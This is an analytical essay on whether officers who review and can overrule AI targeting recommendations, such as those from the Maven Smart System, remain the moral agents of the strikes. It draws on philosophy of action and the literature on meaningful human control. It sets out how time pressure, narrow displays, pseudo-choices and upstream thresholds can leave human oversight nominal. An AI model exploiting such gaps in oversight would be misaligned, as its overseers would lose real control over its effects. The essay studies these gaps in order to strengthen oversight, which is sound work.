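# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI tactical assistance: whether supervising and overruling a machine keeps moral agency with the human

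## The arrangement, and what it takes to be a moral agent

In human-in-the-loop oversight of AI tactical assistance, software recommends particular military actions and a human reviews each recommendation before anyone acts on it. Tactical assistance means advice about matters such as which building to strike or where to send a unit, not whether to go to war. The standard name for the software is a decision support system. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the United States military. NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). In October the US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

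Defenders of the arrangement hold the tool model, on which the machine is only a tool and the human who checks its output and can overrule it remains the moral agent of what follows. But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To judge between these views, one needs to know what the human at such a headquarters does, and what a person must know and be able to do to count as the moral agent of a killing.

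### From sensor data to an order to fire

Military staffs used computers to support decisions long before current AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always produces the same output from the same input. Newer systems use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even experts often struggle to trace how these systems get from input to output. Some describe a situation, some predict what may happen next, and some prescribe a course of action, though a single system can do all three.

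Maven begins by gathering data. Its installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Image-recognition models search drone video and satellite pictures for things that look like targets and draw a yellow box around each. Blue boxes mark places that forces may not strike. At the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that adapted Maven for artillery, the models look for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships and show their detections on the whole staff's screens in real time, according to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

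Analysts then review the labels. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the corps developed the system, describes the steps its staff practise. They identify and locate possible targets, narrow them to those that are lawful and valid, rank these by priority and assign each to a firing unit. The software helps with most of these steps. One algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or guns that could carry out a strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A request goes up the chain of command. Once a human approves, the software sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). Maven now also includes large language models. A former technology chief on the project, cited by CSIS, said these can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses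 of action.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early trial at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and showed it to soldiers for confirmation. The soldiers decided the program was right, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The tank was a nomination, which is what staffs call a target or course of action that the machine proposes for approval. The soldiers were the machine's supervisors, and if they had rejected the tank or picked something else, that would have been an override.

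### In, on and off the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a human has over a system. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. A human off the loop has no part once the system is running. This is usually the case with autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because they select and attack targets without human intervention after activation.

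The same machine can move from one category to another. South Korea's Super aEgis II, an automated gun turret built for the border with North Korea, can find, track and shoot a target by itself. Erskine (2024) explains in *AI and the future of IR* that the current version will not fire until an operator enters a password and gives a manual input. That requirement puts a human in the loop, but a change of settings or design could remove the human.

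Decision support systems normally leave a human in or on the loop, since most of them produce advice and have no weapon of their own. But these phrases describe only the human's position, not the quality of their involvement. Someone who approves forty nominations without reading them is still in the loop. Nadibaidze and colleagues make this point about quality, and they are similarly wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human's part in the decision, which would have to be established.

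### The case for the tool model

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the official position in March 2026, during the war with Iran. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said in a video that the trade outlet DefenseScoop reported. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* quotes Frank Whitworth, who headed the intelligence agency then running Maven, calling the system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". There is a serious argument behind these slogans.

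The machine has no aim of its own. It searches for command posts because a commander wants to find them. A human then reviews what it finds and may refuse it, and refusals do happen. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that the example people usually have in mind is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer warning of an American missile launch and did not pass it on. Nothing fires until a human gives the order. If a person did all this with a map and binoculars, nobody would doubt whose act it was. Generals have always depended on staff officers to read reports and propose targets, even when they could not have worked out the advice themselves, and historians do not conclude that those generals were bystanders.

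Hurley (2026), a US Air Force fighter pilot, gives a careful version of the view in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, which discusses aircraft that AI partly controls. He rejects the fashionable phrase "human–machine teaming" because a team shares responsibility, and he wants humans to keep all of it. He speaks instead of augmentation, in which software extends what a pilot can attend to and humans remain responsible for physical action, however many layers of code lie in between. Augmentation may also help moral judgment. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is roughly right, software that gathers the data could leave people more time to think.

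The argument relies heavily on the comparison with staff advice, which is weaker than it looks because a staff officer who proposes a target is also a moral agent. He can notice that the building is next to a clinic and drop the proposal, and he can answer for it if he does not. Hurley recognizes this difference when he says that a flight lead who assigns a group of enemy aircraft to a wingman can focus on other things, because the wingman shares her picture of the situation and can reason ethically. He argues that AI-enabled aircraft cannot, so he wants planners to decide beforehand which powers to withhold from them.

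Probasco reports that in exercises with Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their days moving data, as Cukor's figures suggest, and few of them can have weighed up any given strike. But commanders used to rely partly on other people's consciences, which the software does not replace.

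### Agency, responsibility, accountability and blame

Moral agency is the capacity to understand moral reasons, decide in light of them and act on the decision. Erskine describes it in more detail as the ability to deliberate, to understand and reflect on one's actions and their probable outcomes, to evaluate one's reasons, and to act on the result. War criminals are moral agents too, because the term describes a capacity rather than good conduct.

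A person is morally responsible for a particular deed, such as a strike, if it is right to praise or blame her for it or to demand that she justify it. Erskine adds that responsibility also includes duties before the strike, such as the duty to spare civilians. A person is legally accountable if a court or disciplinary body can require her to answer for the deed under its rules. Blame is something people do to one another, and it can be unfair.

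Exercising moral agency, deserving blame and being blamed do not always occur together. An officer who orders a strike based on skilfully forged intelligence exercises moral agency but may deserve no blame. The public can blame an operator who could not have prevented a disaster. There may also be harms done through machines for which no human can fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call responsibility gaps.

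Hurley uses "moral agency" interchangeably with "responsibility" and "empowerment". If the three were the same, an air force could secure a pilot's moral agency by writing into its regulations that she is responsible. But a regulation that makes her answerable cannot give her an understanding of what the software has done. Most of Hurley's paper concerns the training, testing and interface design needed for that understanding, which implies that a regulation is not enough.

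Responsibility for a particular act requires more than the general capacity for moral agency. The two other standard conditions, control and knowledge, go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance make an act involuntary.

The knowledge condition requires that a person understand, or be able to find out, what she is doing and what may follow. The ability to find out matters because ignorance often excuses a person who had no way to learn the facts, but usually not one who could easily have learned them.

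Under the control condition, what happens must depend in the right way on the person's own decision. Erskine describes this in terms of competence and freedom. The agent must be able to perform the action, and nothing outside her, whether other agents, rigid structures or a lack of resources or power, may prevent her from doing so. In her example, a soldier shoots a civilian under orders, with a gun to her head. We might excuse the soldier because, although she is still a moral agent, she was not free to act as one. In debates on weapons, human control strong enough to ground human responsibility is called meaningful human control, but people disagree about exactly what it requires.

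Both conditions involve the capacity to respond to moral reasons. If a family is sheltering in the basement of a target, for example, that may be a decisive reason against a strike, and a person with this capacity can recognise the reason and hold back because of it. She may have the capacity, however, and still be in a situation that prevents her from learning of the reason. If nothing on the screen or in the room indicates that the family is there, even a very conscientious officer will not respond to it.

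### Why the machine is not the agent, and what that leaves open

Erskine considers it uncontroversial that present AI systems are not moral agents, but she thinks the claim needs an argument, and she makes one by comparing humans, institutions and machines.

Erskine, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, points out that we count people as moral agents although their rationality, understanding and independence are all limited, so the threshold must be fairly modest. Many institutions meet it too, including most states. Such a body has an identity beyond that of its members, persists over time and has a conception of itself as a unit. Its procedures can commit it to a policy that some or all of its members would not have chosen, let it review its reasons, and turn its decisions into action. If a state can bear duties although it has no consciousness or feelings, then a lack of consciousness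 cannot be the reason machines don't qualify.

On Erskine's account, current machines are not moral agents because they lack "reflexive autonomy". Engineers describe the Phalanx, a naval gun system, as autonomous because it can search for, track and destroy incoming targets by itself. Erskine calls this autonomy in a very weak sense, since the Phalanx only reacts. A moral agent can evaluate and revise the aims and rules it started with, could genuinely choose to do otherwise, and acts on its own reasons. Until a machine can do that, its plans and preferences remain those of the people who designed, programmed and operate it.

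If this test is read literally, as the power to rewrite code, machines have come closer to passing it since 2024. CSIS notes that many technology companies now report that AI agents do most of their software development. But a program that rewrites code to pursue a goal someone gave it has not evaluated that goal. A targeting system would pass Erskine's test only if it could reconsider whether to look for command posts at all, and give up the search for its own reasons. Published descriptions of Maven include no such ability. Scholars disagree about whether any machine could ever do this, and Erskine leaves the question open.

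The machine is not the agent, but that does not show that the supervisor who approved the strike is, or how much moral agency any given human was able to exercise. The relevant agent may be someone else, such as the armed force that bought the system, chose the categories of target and set the pace of work. An armed force or a state might control its machines quite well while the officer at the screen controls very little, in which case the tool model would fit the institution but not the officer. It may also be that nobody involved satisfies the knowledge and control conditions for this particular strike.

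Erskine agrees with the tool model that these systems are tools and that duties of restraint remain with humans and institutions. She worries that people may stop seeing it that way. A supervisor can come to see herself as taking instructions from the machine, and feel her burden lighten because she seems to share it, even though the machine cannot carry any of it.

Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, goes further, arguing that decision support systems are "active participants" in decision-making rather than passive tools, and that they can undermine human moral agency. His article deals with strategic decisions, but the point would carry over to tactical ones. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a thing can shape a decision without being an agent. A map that omits a village may determine where the shells land, but nobody holds the map responsible.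 So one can accept much of what Johnson says about influence and still deny that the machine decides anything in the moral sense. In an earlier essay, *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, Johnson (2024) distinguished a machine that behaves ethically from a machine that humans use ethically. The tool model requires only that humans use the machine ethically, which depends on the circumstances of the person using it.

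### An officer with two minutes

Suppose an officer at a headquarters has a list of proposed targets on her screen. The first is a building that the software has identified as an enemy command post, with a confidence score of 87 per cent. She has two minutes to approve or reject it. If she approves, the order goes to a rocket battery.

Two minutes is a realistic figure. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that Maven will allow a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided those evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

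The officer, like nearly all adults, is a moral agent in the general sense. To act as one here, she would need several things.

- She would need to know what the 87 per cent measures. It could be how closely an image resembles the command posts in the training data, which is not the same as the chance that this building is a command post today.
- She would need some idea of the evidence. Hurley asks that systems report the type of sensor, its position and the time of collection along with the confidence figure. Vehicles outside a building on Tuesday may mean little by Friday.
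- She would need to know who else is in or near the building. The rules of distinction and proportionality forbid attacking civilians, and forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. A score for "command post" does not count the neighbours.
- She would need a way to find out more, such as an analyst to question or another drone pass, and the authority to let the two minutes run over while she does it.
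- Her rejection would have to work. If the same building comes back through another cell ten minutes later, or if officers who reject too often lose their posts, her refusal is worth less than it appears.
- She would need the experience to recognise a reason against the strike when she sees one, and the belief that the decision is hers to make.

The threshold for agency is modest and does not require certainty. Commanders in earlier wars ordered strikes on much less evidence than a modern headquarters can obtain. An officer who relies on a well-tested system, knows roughly where it goes wrong and can stop to ask a question may meet the knowledge condition about as well as those commanders did, perhaps better.

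But only the last item on the list concerns the officer herself. The others depend on how engineers built the display, what her commanders will tolerate and how fast the nominations arrive. Suppose those other items are all missing, she approves the strike, and the building does turn out to be a command post. The strike was lawful and hit its intended target, but her judgment had almost nothing to do with that.

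## Whether a power to overrule amounts to control

The officer with two minutes can reject what the software proposes. Defenders of the tool model rely mainly on this power, and say the strike is hers because she could have stopped it. A well-known argument in the philosophy of action supports them.

### The driver who never brakes

In his 1978 paper *The Problem of Action*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt argues that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, takes the passage to mean that control can be passive, in that the driver must be able to intervene but need not do anything.

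Frankfurt held that a person guides a movement if she herself stands ready to correct it while it is under way. Her pupils adjust reliably to light, but she does not guide their movement, because she is not the one adjusting them.

The tool model depends on something close to this. A supervisor who lets a whole shift of nominations through unchanged looks idle, as the driver does. But if the driver is guiding the car, then the supervisor is guiding the strikes she allows, provided she would have stopped a bad one.

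The example assumes, though, that the driver can see the road, knows from years of practice what drifting towards a ditch looks like, has a working brake, and will not have his pay docked for using it. Suppose someone paints over the windscreen and gives him a dial that reads "road clear: 87 per cent". He is as willing to brake as before, and the brake works as well, but he will now brake only when the reading drops. If the dial does not register ditches, he cannot keep the car out of one. He may still guide its speed, which he can feel.

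A person may guide one feature of a process and not another, so it is not enough to ask whether she guides the process. The officer may well guide the timing of a strike and the choice of battery. If the drone feed shows the street, she may also guide whether the strike happens while a funeral procession is passing. But she does not guide whether it kills a family in the basement if nothing available to her would have revealed them.

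### Black, who stands by

A person can also have the power to intervene in an action that is plainly someone else's. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man, Black, who wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. In Di Nucci's version, the action is killing a man named Smith. Black watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against the killing, Black will force him into it with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

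Frankfurt used the case to challenge the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise, which hardly any philosopher disputed at the time. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. Yet Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

Black is the more interesting of the two men for supervisors. He was ready and able to intervene effectively, like the driver on the hill, but the killing is still Jones's act. Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt cannot hold both his guidance view of action and his 1969 example. If guidance is what makes something a person's action, then Black kills Smith in the version where he takes over, and Jones does not. It is then no longer true that Jones would have killed Smith whatever happened. Di Nucci adds in a footnote that on the guidance view Black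 seems to take part even when he does nothing, because he keeps the capacity to correct Jones.

This result is awkward for anyone who bases the tool model on guidance alone. Several people at a headquarters may be able to halt a strike, including a legal adviser, the officer's commander and that commander's superior. If readiness to intervene were enough for authorship, all of them would have authored every strike they allowed.

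A defender can reply that Jones is a person and the software is not, so in the military case there is no Jones for the act to belong to. That is true of the software, but the act may still belong to the people who set it to work. The supervisor can also prevent a killing, whereas Black could only have made one happen, and this difference counts against her. Someone who knew or should have known about a killing and could easily have prevented it bears serious responsibility for letting the victim die, though that is a different charge from killing him.

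### Approving and not stopping

Whether the supervisor is more like Black or more like Jones depends partly on whether she is on the loop or in it. If she is on the loop and does not press stop, she may have looked and agreed, or she may have been watching another screen. If she is in the loop, her approval is one of the causes of the killing, so she is not standing by. The tool model is stronger when she is in the loop, which is why officials who defend it talk about humans making the final decision.

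But someone who acts may exercise no more judgment than someone who does nothing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example, borrowed from earlier writers on weapons, of a person whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also point out that someone may be able to influence one part of a process while the parts she cannot influence matter more morally. The coasting driver, by contrast, does nothing yet exercises judgment the whole way down, because he is paying attention and would brake for a child.

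He differs from the button-pusher in how each would have behaved if there had been a reason to stop. A theory of responsibility from the 1990s makes this idea precise.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out their theory of guidance control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They agreed with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible for an act without having had an alternative, and focused on the process that led to the act, which they called its mechanism. They held that a person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism is "moderately reason-responsive" and is her own.

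A mechanism responds to reasons if, given a strong reason to act differently, it would usually lead the person to recognise the reason and act on it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls the ability to recognise reasons receptivity and the ability to act on them reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza's agoraphobic is receptive but not reactive, because he sees that someone in the street needs his help but cannot make himself leave the house. The officer is more likely to have the opposite problem, in that she would hold fire if she learned about the family but never does learn about them.

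The theory uses other possible situations only to test the mechanism that was actually at work. Suppose a conscientious officer at the end of a long shift approves a strike out of a habit of accepting anything that scores above 85. She would spot the problem if she studied the file, but the mechanism at work is her habit, which responds to scores. Her general conscientiousness does not count here, because she is not using it to make the decision.

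A mechanism is the person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do so, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her because of them, and she must base both beliefs on evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He knows he is relying on the coin, so he has to answer for the outcome.

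The coin example is one of the better arguments for the tool model. An officer who knowingly adopts the rule "approve everything above 85" is responsible for that rule, and she cannot blame the software if it leads to a wrongful killing. That seems correct if she chose the rule and understood it. But the man with the coin knows everything relevant about coins. An officer has taken on much less responsibility if her commanders gave her the rule along with a quota and she has no idea how often a building that scores 87 turns out to be civilian.

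### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to cases where people act through machines. They treat the software, its interface and the people around it as a single decision-making mechanism and ask whether it meets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

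Tracking is their version of reason-responsiveness. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To spell this out they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if her belief would have varied with the facts. Their example is a method for finding out whether children are present at a target:

- If there were no children at the target, the method would not report any.
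- If there were children at the target, the method would report them.

Both statements have to be true across a good range of situations. The method may be probabilistic, though, and people have to decide how much reliability is enough. The facts must also affect what happens. If the presence of children is a decisive reason to hold fire, the system as a whole must hold fire when children are present.

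A system can give right answers for a long time without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by relying on the snow behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. A model that recognised command posts by the aerials on their roofs could do well in tests and then mark a hospital as one.

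In the officer's case, the system consists of the model, the display, the officer and the battery. The model searches for command posts and has no category for families in basements, so only the officer could pick up that reason, perhaps by noticing washing on a line. Her presence can therefore make the system track the reasons that matter, but only if the picture is good enough to show the washing and she has time to look at it.

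Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition can be met by a system that tracks the reasons of designers, commanders or legislators rather than hers, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also uses this literature's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons bear on what to do right now, such as braking for a pedestrian, while distal reasons are broader plans or values, such as getting home safely. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still respond badly to distal ones.

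The same could happen with tactical assistance. A system might respond very well to the reason for hitting a launcher before it moves but not at all to the commander's aim of keeping local people on his side. No single strike has to conflict with that aim, and the thirtieth in a district may look no worse on screen than the third. A supervisor who only judges one nomination at a time has no obvious point at which to object. Baum and colleagues, who write about AI agents rather than targeting software, conclude that people must also set limits before a system starts work.

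Kozlovski raises a different difficulty, that reasons often do not settle a choice. Someone deciding between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal. Proportionality judgments seem to be like this. There is no common unit for the value of a command post and the lives of three neighbours, and within some range decent, well-informed officers could disagree without any being mistaken. If the software recommends a strike in such a case, the recommendation is not wrong, but the display does not indicate that the reasons left the matter open. Kozlovski discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people resolve such choices by committing themselves to one option, and in doing so shape who they are. If she is right, the officer's own agency counts most in borderline strikes, but a confidence score does not distinguish these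 from other strikes.

Tracing, the counterpart of ownership, requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who may have no control when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Someone's responsibility for a machine's effects can likewise go back to a time before it was running.

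Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots whose aircraft have automatic collision avoidance. A pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check, whether the system will let him do what he may have to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and they failed to do theirs, they are responsible.

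It is uncertain whether anyone satisfies the tracing condition for the officer's strike. The engineers may know how often the model is wrong on test images, but they have never seen this street. The officer can see the street but may not know the error rate, and the official who approved the purchase may know neither. Together they could have all the understanding the condition requires, even if none of them has enough individually.

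Kozlovski borrows a hypothetical case from earlier philosophical work. Herbert, who makes a company's hiring decisions, rejects an applicant called April because an accredited system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for thinking it is not, and he cannot inspect its reasoning. He knows that he is turning April down but not that he is discriminating against her, so Kozlovski concludes that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination. Herbert also cannot explain the decision beyond saying that he followed the recommendation, which makes him more of a messenger. An officer who approves a strike because of an opaque score is in much the same position, but the stakes are far higher, so she needs better grounds for relying on the system than Herbert did.

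The supervisor may not be in control even if the system passes both tests. A system can satisfy tracking by responding to a legislator's reasons, and tracing through a single designer's understanding. The two conditions were meant for judging whole systems, and they work well for that. But the tool model's claim is about the supervisor in particular, so one has to ask whether the system responds to her reasons and whether she has the required understanding.

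Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, come closer to doing this. They turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for:

- People define explicitly the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate, and the system stays within them.
- The humans and the software have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits.
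- A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- Clear links connect what the software does to decisions by humans who are aware of their responsibility.

The property about ability and authority applies directly to the power to overrule. On this view, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on what the software recommends. She has full authority but is not using any ability to judge the candidates. A headquarters violates this principle if it gives the officer full authority to reject a strike and all of the responsibility, but very little ability to tell when she should reject it.

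### Choices in form only

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions under which a supervisor can be expected to reduce the risk. Two of them, causal power over the system or its effects and epistemic access to the situation, are close to the control and knowledge conditions. The supervisor also needs the self-control to decide on a course of action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, which means she has to want to do the job properly.

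According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much knowledge or power is needed depends on the setting. An overseer can lack self-control because of drugs or a seizure, but also because the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

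They also describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence a system. Examples are a stop button that does not work and supervisor input that the workplace ignores by default. They distinguish these from options that are merely unattractive. Stopping a whole production line for no reason would be silly, but it is a real option because the line would stop.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel about supervising a drone when software restricts their choices. They worry that designers will add "pseudo-choices" so that supervisors appear to have a say. Citing Sterz, they hold that oversight of this kind is neither effective nor a basis for moral responsibility, and that it should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

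The argument is persuasive about effectiveness but goes slightly too far about responsibility, as Frankfurt's example of Jones shows. Three officers could have a "reject" button that, because of a fault, sends the same fire order as "approve".

Anna does not know about the fault. She studies the file for an hour, concludes that the building is a command post and worth the risk to the neighbours, and approves the strike. She could not have prevented it, but the fault did not influence her decision, and it would be strange to excuse her because of the fault. Ben knows about the fault and clicks "approve" because his choice makes no difference. He should have reported the fault, but he has not judged that the building ought to be hit. Clara does not know about the fault, decides against the strike and presses "reject". The rockets launch anyway, and nobody could sensibly call the strike her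 decision.

All three had a pseudo-choice, and their oversight did nothing to protect the people in the building. Yet Anna is responsible in a way that Clara is not. The lack of an alternative therefore removes responsibility for an approval when the supervisor tried to refuse, or went along because refusing was pointless, but not in every case. Someone who looks only at the record of fire orders cannot tell the three supervisors apart.

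### A thousand targets in five seconds

A supervisor may also have a button that works perfectly and still control very little. Simpson gives an example based on the Phalanx naval gun in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. Today an operator can approve each engagement that the Phalanx recommends, or let it fire freely and monitor it. Simpson imagines a future version that defends a ship against a swarm of drones up to 500 metres away and has to engage 1,000 targets within five seconds. The designers want to keep a human in the loop, so the weapon fires only while an operator holds down a button.

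The weapon spends five milliseconds on each target, so if the operator notices something wrong and takes a quarter of a second to let go, it will have engaged another 50. Formally, she has authorised all thousand engagements. Simpson finds it "highly dubious" that she is responsible for them in a way that would make her individually liable for mistakes. He adds that it would be exploitative for a military to put her there to have someone to hold liable.

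The case is useful because it meets nearly all the conditions for control. She knows what the weapon is for, she is willing to stop it, and releasing the button works. By Frankfurt's standard she guides the burst of fire as a whole, much as the driver guides the car. She can decide whether to begin, and if she knew beforehand that a rescue helicopter was inside the swarm, she would have to answer for pressing the button. But she cannot respond to anything about an individual target, such as number 412.

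van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, offer a way to describe this. They want humans to make all the moral decisions in a military team, on condition that nobody gives them an impossible task, and they count a task as impossible if the human has too little time or information. They also note that a decision may come well before its effect. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits a ship, because a human made it at launch. Simpson's operator at most makes one decision of this kind, just before the first shot. The continuous approval that follows adds nothing to it.

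The button case cannot show by itself that the officer at the headquarters lacks control. She has two minutes rather than five milliseconds, and software that finds buildings does not have to act faster than a swarm. Simpson has a separate argument for commanders who have plenty of time.

In a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder. The program estimated that a human would have played it once in 10,000 times, and the move later seemed to have decided the game. Simpson expects military software to produce similar advice, such as sending a tank into a town where any trained officer would send infantry. The commander cannot assess such a plan on its merits, because it is a bad one by every rule she knows. She can only go by how reliable the system has been in general, and establishing that was mainly the job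 of the people who tested and approved it. So if she uses the system as instructed and the plan goes wrong, Simpson thinks responsibility rests mainly with the institution.

Simpson then extends this argument to every recommendation from an approved system, including those that look ordinary. The argument is much weaker here, because it relied on the commander being unable to judge anything in the plan for herself, and she can judge much of an ordinary plan. An officer who looks at a nominated building can often see whether there is a playground next door, even if an official has approved the software. Simpson also argues that commanders have a duty to follow the advice where the military knows that it leads to better results, with less risk to soldiers and civilians. Commanders in an army that took this view could still override the system, but the army would regard most overrides as a breach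 of duty.

### What a real override requires

These cases suggest that a power to overrule gives the supervisor control over a strike only if she has time, information, an alternative that works, and the freedom to overrule without penalty.

The time an officer needs depends on the nomination. Two minutes may be ample for a tank in an open field and far too little for an apartment block. Sterz and colleagues point out that severe time pressure deprives a person first of knowledge and, in extreme cases, of the power to act, because the chance to intervene passes before she can reach the button. Even if the average time per decision is generous, the officer needs permission to suspend the deadline on the one case in fifty that worries her, which is difficult to grant in a headquarters that plans for a thousand decisions an hour.

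For an officer to have control over a strike, the information she sees has to include possible reasons against it. If a display shows her only ten signs that a building is a command post, she would approve the strike whether or not a family was in the courtyard. A single recent picture of the courtyard might give her more control than all ten signs.

The supervisor needs, at the least, to be able to stop the strike reliably by rejecting it, but the range of options she is given also matters. Van Diggelen and colleagues recount a situation that an American colonel described from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and there might have been families inside. The soldiers could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Suppose that software presents only the first option to a distant supervisor, who may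 approve or reject it. Rejecting it is a real choice by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, since it would save the building. But as far as she can tell, it means abandoning the soldiers, and very few people would do that. If the screen also showed a route by which the soldiers could withdraw, she would face a different decision, although her power to overrule would be the same.

Penalties are harder to assess, because they rarely excuse anyone. An officer who approves a strike she believes is unlawful because she fears losing her post has less excuse than a soldier with a gun to her head. Most penalties are much milder than losing a post. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overruling a system may hold back from doing so if they think they could not explain themselves well.

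In the paper that introduced Black, Frankfurt also considered several versions of a man who is threatened after he has already decided to do what the threat demands. One is so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him. Another panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts out of fear alone. A third takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but in fact acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt held the first and third men responsible for what they did, but not the second. He conceded that it would be very difficult for anyone to know what had really happened in the third man's case.

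The same holds for a supervisor who must write a report when she rejects a nomination but not when she approves one. She may have approved a strike because she judged it right, or because she was tired and did not want to write the report. Her commanders cannot tell which from the log, and after a few months she may not be sure herself.

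## What the machine has settled before the human looks

Suppose the officer's one-page file on the suspected command post was drawn from four weeks of drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted calls covering a town of 5,000 buildings. Engineers, commanders and the software together determined what went on that page, and she can overrule only what reaches her.

### From a town to a page

Someone has already chosen which sources feed the system before the officer sees its output. If it takes in radio signals and overhead pictures but no messages from the aid agency that runs the local clinic, she cannot weigh the agency's reports against a strike, and she may not know they exist. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that these systems search enormous amounts of data for patterns but leave out the context that people usually need to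 understand human behaviour.

The system also needs features that mark a target. A model learns these from examples, so some may be features nobody chose. Critics of past targeting practice objected to "signatures", such as being a man of a certain age who carries a weapon in a certain area. People who knew about that rule could at least dispute it. If a model has learned a similar rule from old records, the officer sees only that a man scored highly, so she cannot decide whether, for example, carrying a rifle to a wedding should count as a sign that he is a target.

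A cut-off score also determines which buildings go on the list. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 buildings are command posts. A strict cut-off might list 15 of them along with 10 homes, and a looser one might list 19 of them along with 120 homes. Whoever chooses between these cut-offs must judge how much extra risk to families is worth accepting to find four more command posts. The officer does not make that judgment, but the list she receives depends on it.

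If a reviewer's shift ends before she finishes the list of proposed targets, the order of the list largely determines which strikes she considers. She can reject any target she reviews, but a system that ranks by military value will show her different targets from one that ranks by certainty or by distance from the nearest school.

The options left out also matter, as they did at the apartment building in Afghanistan. The file proposes a rocket strike tonight, and an override would not replace it with two more days of watching or a strike after the neighbours have left for work.

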